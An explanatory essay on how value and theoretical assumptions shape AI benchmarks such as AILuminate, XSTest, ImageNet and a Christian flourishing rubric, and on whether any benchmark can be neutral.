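# Value assumptions in AI benchmarks and the problem of judging one evaluation by another

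## What a benchmark is and where its designers must choose

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to measure and compare AI systems. MNIST, one of the best known, consists of small grey images of handwritten digits. A program assigns a digit to each image, and its score is the share it gets right; current methods reach about 99.87%. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace the practice to 1962, when the Auerbach Corporation began comparing computers on standard sample jobs so that buyers didn't have to weigh every feature of every machine. In the 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US military, adopted the method for speech recognition and machine translation. Competing teams worked from the same data, and a referee scored their programs on examples held back for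 testing. Benchmarks are now the usual way to show progress in machine learning, and Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to them as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

With digits, the task and the thing of interest are nearly the same, but usually they differ. Someone who tests a model on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, usually wants to measure mathematical reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. Such a quality is called a *construct*, a term from psychological testing. Choosing particular tasks and scoring rules to measure a construct is called *operationalisation*. A *metric* is the formula that turns a system's answers into a number, and an *aggregation rule* combines several scores into one score or ranking.

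Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, use the Olympiad case to show how a claim can go far beyond what a score supports. A system that solves 15 of 20 problems has an accuracy of 75%. That score is reasonable evidence that the system can also do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, and Olympiad problems reveal little about either.

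*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. Some theorists treat validity as a property of the test, but the more widely held view is that it belongs to the interpretation of the score, so the same benchmark can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express this second view as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and A is the set of assumptions needed to infer I from M(F). Without A, the score only records how those models did on those items. Designers often leave much of A unstated. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of their construct or none, and slightly under half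 reported no validation. A review like this, which evaluates other evaluations, is called a *meta-evaluation*.

### One benchmark from idea to ranking

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit in which companies and academics develop shared tests. Testers send a chatbot prompts that invite dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers, and count how often it supplies them. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) document version 1.0 in enough detail to show the choices its designers had to make: which construct to measure, which tasks to use, whose answers to count as correct, which errors to treat as most serious, how to combine scores, and what to call the result.

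"Safety" can mean many things. An open working group, made up mostly of researchers and engineers, settled by consensus on twelve hazards, from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation, sexual content and unqualified advice on health, money, law or elections. Version 1.0 left out social bias, environmental impact (which the group considered untestable) and inaccurate medical advice. Annotators check specialised advice for a disclaimer and ignore whether the content is true, so in that category a wrong answer about medication passes if it carries a disclaimer, and a correct answer without one fails.

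The designers next had to turn the hazards into tasks. Three contractors supplied the prompts, and the official test has 12,000, a thousand per hazard. The prompts imitate users who ask outright and users who know enough to offer a pretext, such as being a safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker, and each test consists of one prompt and one answer. Both limits affect the result. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval searched automatically for more effective prompts and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

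Someone must also decide which answers are acceptable. MLCommons has a written standard for this, which is in American English and, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, follows US cultural norms. Three human raters applied the standard to each answer in a sample, and the majority labels were used in training the group of language models that now judges the answers automatically. The raters were told to put their personal views aside, which moves the judgement from them to whoever wrote the standard. Its hate category, for instance, allows answers that demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history, but not for their "sensitive, personal characteristics". A designer who thought political affiliation deserved the same protection as religion would get different scores from the same transcripts.

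The automatic judge can pass a bad answer or fail a good one. Ghosh and colleagues built it to minimise the first mistake and accepted a high rate of the second, reasoning that most chatbots on the market seldom misbehave and the judge must catch the rare cases. They could adjust the balance with a threshold on the judge's uncertainty, so this seemingly technical setting involves a value judgement about which mistake is worse.

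A chatbot can err by answering what it should refuse or by refusing what it should answer. Only the first error lowers an AILuminate grade. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says that a system could produce nothing hazardous and nothing useful, but that such a system would probably be an outlier. Other designers penalize needless refusals. XSTest, a dataset from a team led at Bocconi University, pairs a question about where to buy a gram of coke, which a model should refuse, with one about where to buy a can of coke, which it should answer. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, a collection of results for 26 models, a model gets credit for refusing toxic prompts in one set and for answering harmless but sensitive prompts in the other.

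MLCommons combines its results by taking the percentage of all answers that violate the standard, and every violation counts the same. A chatbot with 60 violations scores 0.5% whether they are all missing disclaimers or all instructions for chemical weapons. Two such chatbots would get different grades for the separate hazards but the same score for the headline grade, which MLCommons intends for non-specialists deciding whether to buy or release a system.

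MLCommons sets most of the grades relative to a reference, which is the higher of the violation rates of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system earns Very Good if its violation rate is at most half the reference, Good if it is less than one and a half times the reference, Fair if it is less than three times, and Poor otherwise. Only Excellent has a fixed threshold, 0.1%, or 12 violations in 12,000. If the reference were 2%, a system with 348 violations (2.9%) would be Good and one with 372 (3.1%) would be Fair. The grades form what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls an ordinal scale. They put systems in order, but the step from Fair to Good need not equal the step from Good to Very Good.

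The weights are more visible in other aggregation rules. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of the company's Intelligence Index, which averages nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science, general), each weighted 25%. On one test of factual knowledge, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations (false answers given as fact) counts for 5%. The designers had to choose this two-to-one ratio, because no fact about language models determines it.

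Designers then have to name the result. Artificial Analysis calls its weighted average "Intelligence". MLCommons calls rates of violation on scripted prompts "safety grades", and on a single page it explains the grade "Good" both as a "competitive" level of safety and as the "minimum acceptable" one. These are different claims, because if every chatbot on the market were unsafe, a competitive one would be unsafe too.

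MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* ranks fifteen systems of the 2024 generation. It rates four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent. Mistral Large rates Fair by itself and Good with a filter on its output. Decisions also shaped the list of systems. Sponsors could include their own, and the French edition leaves out three eligible systems whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked for them to be left out.

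### Two filters and the price of an error

An invented example shows how much it can matter which errors a designer treats as worse. A company wants a filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach its chatbot. It tests two filters on the same 1,000 prompts, 100 harmful and 900 harmless. Filter A misses 20 harmful prompts and blocks 10 harmless ones. Filter B misses 5 harmful prompts and blocks 90 harmless ones.

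A is well ahead on accuracy, the share of prompts a filter handles correctly, with 30 errors to B's 95. But the company may consider a miss worse than a wrongful block. If it counts each miss as *k* wrongful blocks, A's weighted error total is 20*k* + 10 and B's is 5*k* + 90. The totals are equal when 15*k* = 80, so B is the better filter once *k* exceeds about 5.3.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
| --- | --- | --- |
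| Harmful prompts missed (of 100) | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless prompts blocked (of 900) | 10 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| Cost at *k* = 1 | 30 | 95 |
| Cost at *k* = 5 | 110 | 115 |
| Cost at *k* = 6 | 130 | 120 |
| Cost at *k* = 20 | 410 | 190 |

Ranking the filters by accuracy sets *k* to 1, but a designer can make this choice without noticing, because *k* doesn't appear in the formula for accuracy. A filter that blocks nothing has an accuracy of 90% on this test, half a point below B. At the opposite extreme, a designer can count only misses, as AILuminate in effect does for chatbots, in which case a filter that blocks every prompt gets a perfect score.

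Designers who replace accuracy with another standard metric still have to choose which one. Recall, the share of harmful prompts that a filter catches, is 80% for A and 95% for B. Precision, the share of blocked prompts that really were harmful, is 89% for A and 51% for B. B is therefore better on recall and A on precision. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government evaluators, bases the choice on the purpose of the test. In its hiring example, a firm afraid of overlooking strong candidates might prefer recall, and one that wants to screen out weak candidates might prefer precision.

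### Value assumptions and theoretical assumptions

The number *k* expresses a *value assumption*, a judgement about what is good, bad or important. Without such a judgement, the benchmark yields no verdict. A benchmark also needs *theoretical assumptions*, which are factual or explanatory beliefs about the construct and how the test relates to it. For the filter, one such assumption is that the test resembles real use, where perhaps one request in ten is harmful.

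Suppose the true figure is one in a hundred and the filters keep their error rates. Out of 2,000 real requests, A would now miss about 4 and wrongly block about 22, while B would miss about 1 and wrongly block about 198. B is then the better choice only if *k* exceeds about 59. A company that puts *k* at 20 should therefore buy B if the test mix is realistic and A if it is not, which it can check in its own logs. The company can also use logs to inform *k*, for example by finding how often a missed request leads to an injury, but it cannot learn from them how many turned-away customers one injury is worth.

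AILuminate's assumptions can be divided in the same way. Its designers assume that a chatbot's answers to single scripted prompts are a guide to its behaviour with real users, and that a disclaimer protects the person who reads it. These are theoretical assumptions, which evidence could overturn. The decisions to count a missing disclaimer as heavily as help with a chemical weapon, and not to penalise needless refusals, are value assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka draw a related distinction between whether a benchmark captures the task it claims to capture and whether its scores reflect the consequences of the decisions people base on them. Theoretical and value assumptions cannot always be fully separated. Words such as "hate" describe and evaluate at once (philosophers call them thick concepts), and how much evidence a claim needs can depend on the consequences of being wrong, a problem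 known as inductive risk.

Disagreements about benchmarks divide in a similar way. Ghosh and colleagues include with AILuminate a questionnaire listing about fifty ways a benchmark can fail and noting which remedies MLCommons adopted. This meta-evaluation is useful because readers can check it. According to one entry, the automatic judge reliably has a low rate of failing acceptable answers, but the paper's main text reports a high rate of this error. That dispute is about how well the designers carried out the test, and rechecking the judge against human labels would mostly settle it. Whether a chatbot should lose marks for refusing a harmless question is a dispute about what the test should reward, and even a perfect recheck would not settle it.

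Two papers disagree about whether a benchmark can avoid value assumptions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that predefined metrics eliminate the ambiguity of human judgement, though it grants that someone must first decide how to define the capability. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) holds that questions, rubrics, judges and aggregation rules always encode a view of good behaviour. It describes two benchmarks that share their mechanics but differ in the worldview written into the rubric and the judge. If the second paper is right, it is unclear whether a meta-evaluation can decide between benchmarks with different value assumptions, or whether it only adds another standard that needs its own defence, and so on indefinitely.

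## The case that no benchmark is neutral

The claim that no benchmark is neutral has a trivial version and a radical one. The trivial version is that somebody has to choose the tasks, which is true. The radical version is that nobody can choose them without deciding what is good or important, so two honest and competent designers with different values could rank the same systems differently without either making a mistake. There are three main arguments for the radical version, and some prove more than others. They concern what a test leaves out, the words people use for what it measures, and the consequences of wrongly believing its result.

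### What a test leaves out

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of English tasks that researchers used for years as a standard test of language understanding. According to Raji et al., its designers informally asked colleagues for task ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. Most of the remaining tasks test inference, similarity or paraphrase. None tests pragmatics, which is what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.

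The designers of ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs, took their categories almost unchanged from WordNet, an English word database that other researchers built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and 1% from China. If the designers had searched in Hindi, they would have found very different pictures of weddings, and even of spices. Raji and colleagues conclude that "there is no neutral or universal dataset".

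A test can be incomplete without being value-laden, though. There are 810,000 possible sums of two three-digit numbers, and a model's accuracy on a random sample of 1,000 will nearly always be within about three percentage points of its accuracy on all of them. Leaving out the rest does no harm, because the sample was drawn at random from a complete list. No such list exists for "language" or "the visual world", so a designer has to decide what belongs there and how heavily it counts, and no sampling method can make that decision.

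The selection argument is therefore strong against benchmarks that claim to be general and weak against narrow ones. Raji and colleagues similarly recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broad abilities.

A choice of test can also change what a whole field regards as progress. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) examines how neural networks came to dominate AI. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, won ImageNet's annual contest with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. Two years later nearly all the entries were neural networks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had already won four computer vision contests with neural networks in the 16 months before AlexNet's win, but those victories had far less effect, so better performance alone does not explain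 the shift.

Dotan and Milli think size was an important part of the difference. The 2010 ImageNet contest had about 1.46 million images in 1,000 classes, while its main predecessor, PASCAL VOC, had fewer than 20,000 in 20 classes. Neural networks do best with a lot of data and computing power, and other methods often do better with less. Researchers who took ImageNet as the test of progress also accepted that methods should compete where data and computing power are plentiful.

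A contest scored only on errors gives no weight to how much data and computing power a method uses, much as scoring the two filters by accuracy set *k* at 1. According to Dotan and Milli, such scoring leaves out the privacy of the people in the data, the harm to the environment, and the advantage to companies that can afford the hardware. Someone who cared enough about these things could have accepted every number from 2012 and still preferred a method with more errors.

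Dotan and Milli's causal story is hard to test because it rests on timing and on what participants later said. Neural networks also went on to succeed far beyond image recognition, as people who expected the 2012 result to carry over had predicted. But the accuracy of that prediction doesn't settle how much privacy or electricity a lower error rate is worth.

### Words that praise and describe

Companies usually advertise a model's intelligence, safety or helpfulness rather than its weighted average on a set of tests. These words express *thick concepts*, which describe and evaluate at the same time. When people call someone open-minded, they describe how that person responds to new evidence and also approve of it. By contrast, "tall" is purely descriptive, and "good" is almost entirely evaluative.

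*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) applies the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's analysis of IQ research to AI benchmarks. IQ tests and AI benchmarks both consist of standard tasks with a numerical measure of success, and often include weights that combine the results into a ranking. For both, someone has to decide which abilities count as intelligence, and experts disagree about this even within one culture. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that they disagree because "intelligent" is a term of praise, so people who decide which abilities it covers are partly deciding which abilities to prize.

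Some intelligence researchers think statistics can settle what intelligence is. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman named the hidden factor behind this shared variation *g*. By current estimates, *g* accounts for up to nearly half of the variation in IQ scores. If intelligence is *g*, its boundaries seem to be a matter of calculation rather than argument.

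Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that *g* concerns only the most general level of ability. It leaves open how to divide up narrower abilities such as working memory, which are the most relevant ones for AI benchmarks. They also point out that psychologists have long worried that *g* may vary with the set of tests used to calculate it, in which case using *g* does not remove the need to choose among tests.

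Deciding why a test score matters also involves a value judgment. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of IQ tests, called them valid if they improve predictions about a "larger, more important sphere of activity", but someone has to decide which spheres are important. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to find pupils with learning difficulties, which calls for a test that separates weak pupils from average ones. British schools later used intelligence tests to sort children into more and less academic schooling, which calls for a test that is precise around the cut-off for an academic place.

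This argument applies only to benchmarks that claim to measure something thick, meaning a quality whose description includes a value judgment, so it doesn't apply to a count of correctly read digits. Renaming a benchmark doesn't avoid the argument if people still use it to measure such a quality. Artificial Analysis could call its Intelligence Index a weighted average of nine tests, and that name would be unbiased, but buyers who used the average to decide which model is smarter would still be relying on a value judgment about intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li still accept a limited kind of neutrality. Values help determine what goes into a test of intelligence, but they don't justify changing how many items a model got right.

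### How much evidence is enough

The argument from *inductive risk* is broader, because it applies to any construct. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

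Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the harm from accepting it if it is false, and *R* the harm from rejecting it if it is true. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*A* from accepting and *pR* from rejecting, so accepting is better when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If approving an unsafe chatbot is 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the threshold for accepting that a chatbot is safe is 99%.

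How long a test should be also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator wants to catch any chatbot that answers one prompt in 1,000 dangerously. Such a chatbot has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 random prompts without a failure, and about a 0.1% chance of passing one of 6,900. The regulator can calculate these figures, but can't choose between the two tests without judging how bad it would be to let the dangerous chatbot through and how bad it would be to delay a safe one.

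Rudner was writing about the final step, when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found the same problem at earlier stages. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, different groups of pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. Classing borderline slides as cancerous risks needless regulation, while classing them as harmless risks people's health. A benchmark score also depends on many such decisions. Annotators choose which error to risk when they label borderline chatbot answers, and AILuminate's designers did the same when they built a judge that errs towards failing good answers rather than passing bad ones.

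Douglas also limited the argument in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), holding that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not replace it. For example, wanting a chatbot to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

Inductive risk matters for even the simplest benchmark once someone bases a decision on it. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, remarks that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, but people who plan to eat a mushroom might want 99%. Still, the argument is about accepting claims and classifying doubtful cases, so it doesn't show that a bare record of which answers matched a key contains a judgement about how bad an error would be. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey also objected to Rudner that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide which claims to accept.

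### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, make the stronger claim that it is impossible to build a benchmark of how ethical an AI system is.

A benchmark compares a system's answers with a *ground truth*, a set of correct answers. In their main argument, LaCroix and Luccioni say that in ethics these answers would have to be moral facts. The designer of an ethics benchmark therefore assumes *moral realism*, the view that moral claims are true or false independently of what anyone thinks, and also assumes that people can find out which are true. Many philosophers reject realism. Non-cognitivists think "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, while error theorists think all such claims are false. If either group is right, LaCroix and Luccioni argue, there are no moral facts to serve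 as the ground truth.

People have proposed substitutes for moral facts. On the Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, for example its passengers or some pedestrians. A designer could score a system by how closely it agrees with the average visitor, but inferring what a car ought to do from those answers requires a further moral premise.

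Other researchers have suggested using moral dilemmas from philosophy. In one famous pair, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley, in the first case by diverting it towards one person and in the second by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. Some utilitarians would act in both cases, and some followers of Kant would refuse to push. Philosophers use the pair to bring out this disagreement, so marking one answer as correct in a dataset means taking a side.

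The argument has a gap as a proof of impossibility. LaCroix and Luccioni deliberately leave open whether moral realism is true, so they have so far shown only that the designer relies on a disputed premise. They try to close the gap with a second argument, meant to hold even if realism is true. Rare situations keep arising, no dataset can cover them all, and in ethics a rare failure can be a disaster. But this is also true of driving and medicine, where incomplete tests are still useful. The second argument gives good reason to distrust a high score, but it doesn't show that scoring is impossible.

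The best reply to the main argument is that correct answers don't require moral realism. People invented the rules of chess, and there are still legal and illegal moves. A designer can likewise write a code of conduct and test systems against it, and the systems' answers will be right or wrong by that code whatever the truth about metaethics. Some opponents of realism also allow for moral truth. Simon Blackburn, for example, thinks that moral claims express attitudes and that people may still properly call them true.

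The reply justifies using the benchmark but not calling it a benchmark of ethics. A system's score for following a code shows how ethical the system is only if the code is good, and people disagree about whether it is. LaCroix and Luccioni could accept such a benchmark, since they want researchers to talk about "values" instead of "ethics" and to say whose values they mean. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) takes the same approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. For LaCroix, the question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at the expense of what.

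A benchmark can also avoid giving a verdict. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis, proposes a benchmark that compares a model's answers to questions from the World Values Survey with people's answers in different countries. On whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. No country's answers count as correct. Even so, Johnson had to choose a survey, some questions and their wording. In one trial, the answers of LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, changed when Johnson replaced "not important" with "unimportant". Johnson doesn't claim that the method is neutral, and holds that measuring instruments help to create what they record.

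### Changing the worldview in the rubric

The two benchmarks of human flourishing mentioned earlier give an idea of how much values can change a score. Both come from Gloo, a US company that makes technology for churches and other Christian organisations, and cover seven dimensions of a good life, from health and finances to faith. The general version's rubric (the written scoring guide) is meant to accommodate many worldviews. The Christian version grades answers on whether they fit an account of flourishing based on the Nicene Creed, a statement of belief that most churches share. Language models playing expert judges grade the answers in both versions, and for the Christian one the team rewrote each judge as a Christian expert.

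*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* gives results for 20 models from December 2025, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. About 57% of the 807 questions call for judgement, and the rest have factual answers. The average score is 78 out of 100 on the general version and 61 on the Christian one. Every model scores lower on the Christian version, by 10 to 22 points, but the drop depends heavily on the subject.

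| Dimension | Fall in points | Christian version | General version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Character | 10 | 56 | 66 |
| Relationships | 11 | 73 | 84 |
| Finances | 16 | 67 | 83 |
| Meaning | 19 | 55 | 74 |
| Happiness | 21 | 61 | 82 |
| Faith | 31 | 48 | 79 |

In one example, a user is struggling to forgive a friend. A typical model answer describes forgiveness as good for the user's healing and suggests journaling and a therapist. This answer scores well on the general version and badly on the Christian one, because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping rather than a duty. An answer that cites Paul's letter to the Ephesians and suggests prayer scores well on the Christian version.

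The ranking changes too. xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 share first place on the general version with 85, but on the Christian version they score 63 and share eighth place with Claude Opus 4. A Qwen3 model rises from joint sixth to first. Of the 190 pairs of models, 30 swap places. Most of the order stays the same, partly because the weakest models score badly under either rubric.

Even the formula for the overall score has a theological reason. Gloo's team uses the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results, on the premise that a flourishing life must hold together as a whole. A model that scores 90 on health and 40 on faith has a higher ordinary average than one that scores 62 on both (65 to 62), but a lower geometric mean (60 to 62).

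The questions may have changed along with the rubric and the judges. The team calls the two sets of questions identical in one passage and "aligned but revised" in another. If they differ, that may account for some of the fall. Two judge models produced consistent rankings on a subset of the questions, but both were from OpenAI, and the team leaves checks by theologians and pastors for future work.

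Gloo's team concludes that current models default to a secular outlook. The results give this some support, but a rubric that rewards theological grounding was likely to lower the scores of models that hadn't been told to answer as Christians, and the team didn't test models with that instruction. The results are better evidence about benchmarks than about models. Two rubrics can rank different models first even if neither contains an error, and how much their results differ depends on the subject. Christian and secular advice on health is much the same, so the choice of worldview makes little difference there.

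### Whose conventions count as correct

Gloo's designers built their values into its benchmark on purpose. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (October 2026), Nayeem and Rafiei looked for assumptions that designers may never have noticed. Their three audits covered 11 well-known text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images.

For the first audit, Nayeem and Rafiei searched the 11 text benchmarks automatically for spellings, dates, times and units, and sorted the matches into American forms and others. American forms were the majority in all 11, ranging from 62.4% of matches in MedQA, which uses medical exam questions, to 94.4% in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA figure is based on a small share of the benchmark, because under 8% of its items contain any such form, compared with 78% in DROP, a test of reading comprehension. When they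 left out spelling, American forms were still the majority in eight of the 11, but made up only 22.5% of the matches in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

Nayeem and Rafiei also checked whether these conventions affect scores. They took correct answers to DROP questions and rewrote them with a different spelling or date order, as in "21 April 2025" for "April 21, 2025". The strict measure in DROP's official scorer requires a match with the stored answer after some tidying up. All the original answers passed, but only a third of the rewritten ones did. The test used only 12 pairs of answers, so the true drop for answers of this kind could plausibly be from 36 to 92 percentage points. The score on DROP's more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for shared words, fell from 100% to 77.2%. For 33 TruthfulQA answers, rewriting did not change the number marked correct by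 two of the scoring rules. Nayeem and Rafiei picked answers that have a variant form, so the experiment shows that a scorer can mark down a correct answer, but not how many points a real model would lose.

The second audit counted the countries named in the captions of the five image collections. The United States came first in four, with 13.6% to 21.2% of the captions that the program could assign to a country, and Iceland was narrowly ahead in the fifth. The correlation between a country's share of captions and its share of GDP averaged 0.78. The use of English only partly explains the US lead. In a separate sample of French, German, Spanish and Japanese captions, the US share was 8.5%, compared with 20% in English, but the ten largest economies still had more than half of the total. Developers mostly use collections like these to train models, so this audit is better evidence about training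 data than about benchmarks.

For the third, two annotators read the public documentation of all 16 resources and scored each from 0 to 2 on six topics, where 2 meant that a reader could inspect the evidence. All 16 scored 2 for explaining where their content came from. All 16 also mentioned the users or settings the results were meant for, but none in a form that anyone could check. Nine gave some information about their annotators, and four about conventions such as spelling or units. These results fit the gaps Bean and colleagues found in their review of 445 benchmarks.

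Using American spelling in a benchmark hardly amounts to a moral view. If DROP's scorer rejects a correct answer because of its date order, that is an implementation error that a few lines of code could fix. But designers can't use code to settle how much of an image collection should come from each country. Weighting countries equally gives India about 0.5% of the images, while weighting people equally gives it about 18%. Taking whatever the web supplies weights countries roughly by wealth.

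### Factual assumptions and ethical ones

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that most of a benchmark's assumptions are about facts. To decide what a wrong answer reveals about a model, a designer needs a theory of how ability produces answers, and this theory may have nothing to do with ethics. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025), which the machine learning conference ICML published in 2026, shows how much can depend on that theory.

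They argue that most benchmarks implicitly rely on *classical test theory*, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. In practice, this means averaging over the questions as if each were equally informative. *Item response theory*, which testing agencies use for adaptive exams, treats ability as a hidden quantity θ. The probability of a correct answer is σ(*a*θ − *b*), where *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

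An invented example shows how the theories can disagree. A test has four questions of equal difficulty (*b* = 0). Two have a discrimination of *a* = 1 and two have *a* = 2. Model X answers only the first two correctly, and model Y only the last two. Both have an accuracy of 50%, so classical test theory rates them equal. Under item response theory, the best estimate of ability, θ, is about −0.42 for X and +0.42 for Y. The choice of theory therefore determines whether the models tie or Y wins, even though no one has made a moral judgement.

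Jo and Wilson applied several measurement theories to seven open models on eight tasks. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly gave the same rankings, but one Qwen model with equal accuracy on two tasks got a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. Two other theories, which break ability down into skills, led to different explanations of why the models did badly at recommending films. One could attribute this only to weak social reasoning. The other also allowed for gaps in world knowledge, and its estimates of the models' social reasoning were much higher.

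The sceptic is right about cases like this. Whether a model recommends the wrong film because it misunderstands people or because it doesn't know the films is a factual question, and more testing could help to answer it. The assumption that errors are random, which Jo and Wilson also criticise, is factual too. Language models often change their answers when someone rephrases a question, and most benchmarks use only one phrasing of each, but a designer can test several. Factual assumptions like these are not evidence that benchmarks contain ethical values, and people who treat every hidden assumption as a moral one overstate their case.

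But the radical version of the claim requires only one value assumption that affects the verdict. Jo and Wilson don't think any theory of capability is best for all purposes, and they first ask evaluators to state what a higher score should mean. The answer depends partly on what the score is for. If the four questions in the example are puzzles, a researcher looking for signs of a new ability has reason to be more interested in Y. If they represent four equally ill patients, X and Y have each helped two, and Y's higher θ gives a hospital no reason to prefer it.

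## Three arguments that a benchmark can still be neutral

A defender of neutral benchmarks can accept that choosing between two filters requires values, but deny that the benchmark has to supply them. Designers could report what follows from each set of values and let readers choose. They could ask only questions that a machine can grade. Or they could test systems on every possible task, so that they don't have to choose among tasks.

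### Leaving the values to the reader

A hospital and a games company that disagree about how bad a miss is can both accept the claim "If a miss is more than 5.3 times as bad as a wrongful block, filter B is the better choice." The claim follows from the test results by arithmetic. Whether its condition holds is a value judgement, and only a reader who wants advice has to make it.

In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, the philosopher Ernest Nagel (1961) separates two things that people call value judgements. A *characterising* judgement, which can be neutral, estimates how far something has a recognised property, as when a physiologist counts an animal's red blood cells and concludes that it is anaemic. An *appraising* judgement expresses approval or disapproval, as when the physiologist adds that anaemia is bad. People can characterise without appraising, but they can't consistently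 deplore an animal's anaemia without first judging that it is anaemic. "Anaemic" has no sharp boundary, because a normal cell count varies with age and altitude, but Nagel holds that this doesn't make the diagnosis a moral opinion.

Claims about means and ends can also be separated from value judgments. In Nagel's example, someone who needs a car but lacks the money can borrow from a bank or from friends, but hates owing friends a favour. That dislike determines which loan they choose, but not whether either loan would pay for the car. By this reasoning, a tester who reports that 60 of a chatbot's 12,000 answers break a written standard is characterising the chatbot, while a tester who calls it "Good" is appraising it.

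Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) uses a similar division of labour against Rudner's argument from inductive risk. Jeffrey imagines a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants it for children and a vet wants it for pet monkeys. How serious a mistake would be depends on the use, which the hypothesis that the batch is clean doesn't specify. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will therefore serve one of them badly, and even the strictest standard would fail the vet. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

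Suppose the scientist reports a 99% probability that the batch is clean. If the doctor thinks using a contaminated batch would be 999 times as bad as discarding a clean one, the doctor needs a probability of at least 99.9% and won't use the batch. If the vet puts the ratio at 19, the vet needs only 95% and will use it. They reach opposite decisions from the same report, though neither has reason to fault the scientist.

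Rudner had already answered this, in a passage Jeffrey quotes. Anyone who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that 99% is the right figure, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, but he listed the objection among the most serious difficulties for the proposal and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

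Betz (2013) offers a better reply in *In defence of the value free ideal*. He argues that scientists who are unsure of a probability can make a weaker claim. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors a scale for doing this. If they understand a quantity well, they state a full probability distribution. If they know less, they give a range, an order of magnitude, or only the direction of change, and when they know least, they report that the process is poorly understood. Douglas objects that somebody must still judge whether the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the things policymakers already take for granted, such as that coal burns or that Africa is larger than Australia. Those claims could in principle be false, but no sensible decision depends on that possibility.

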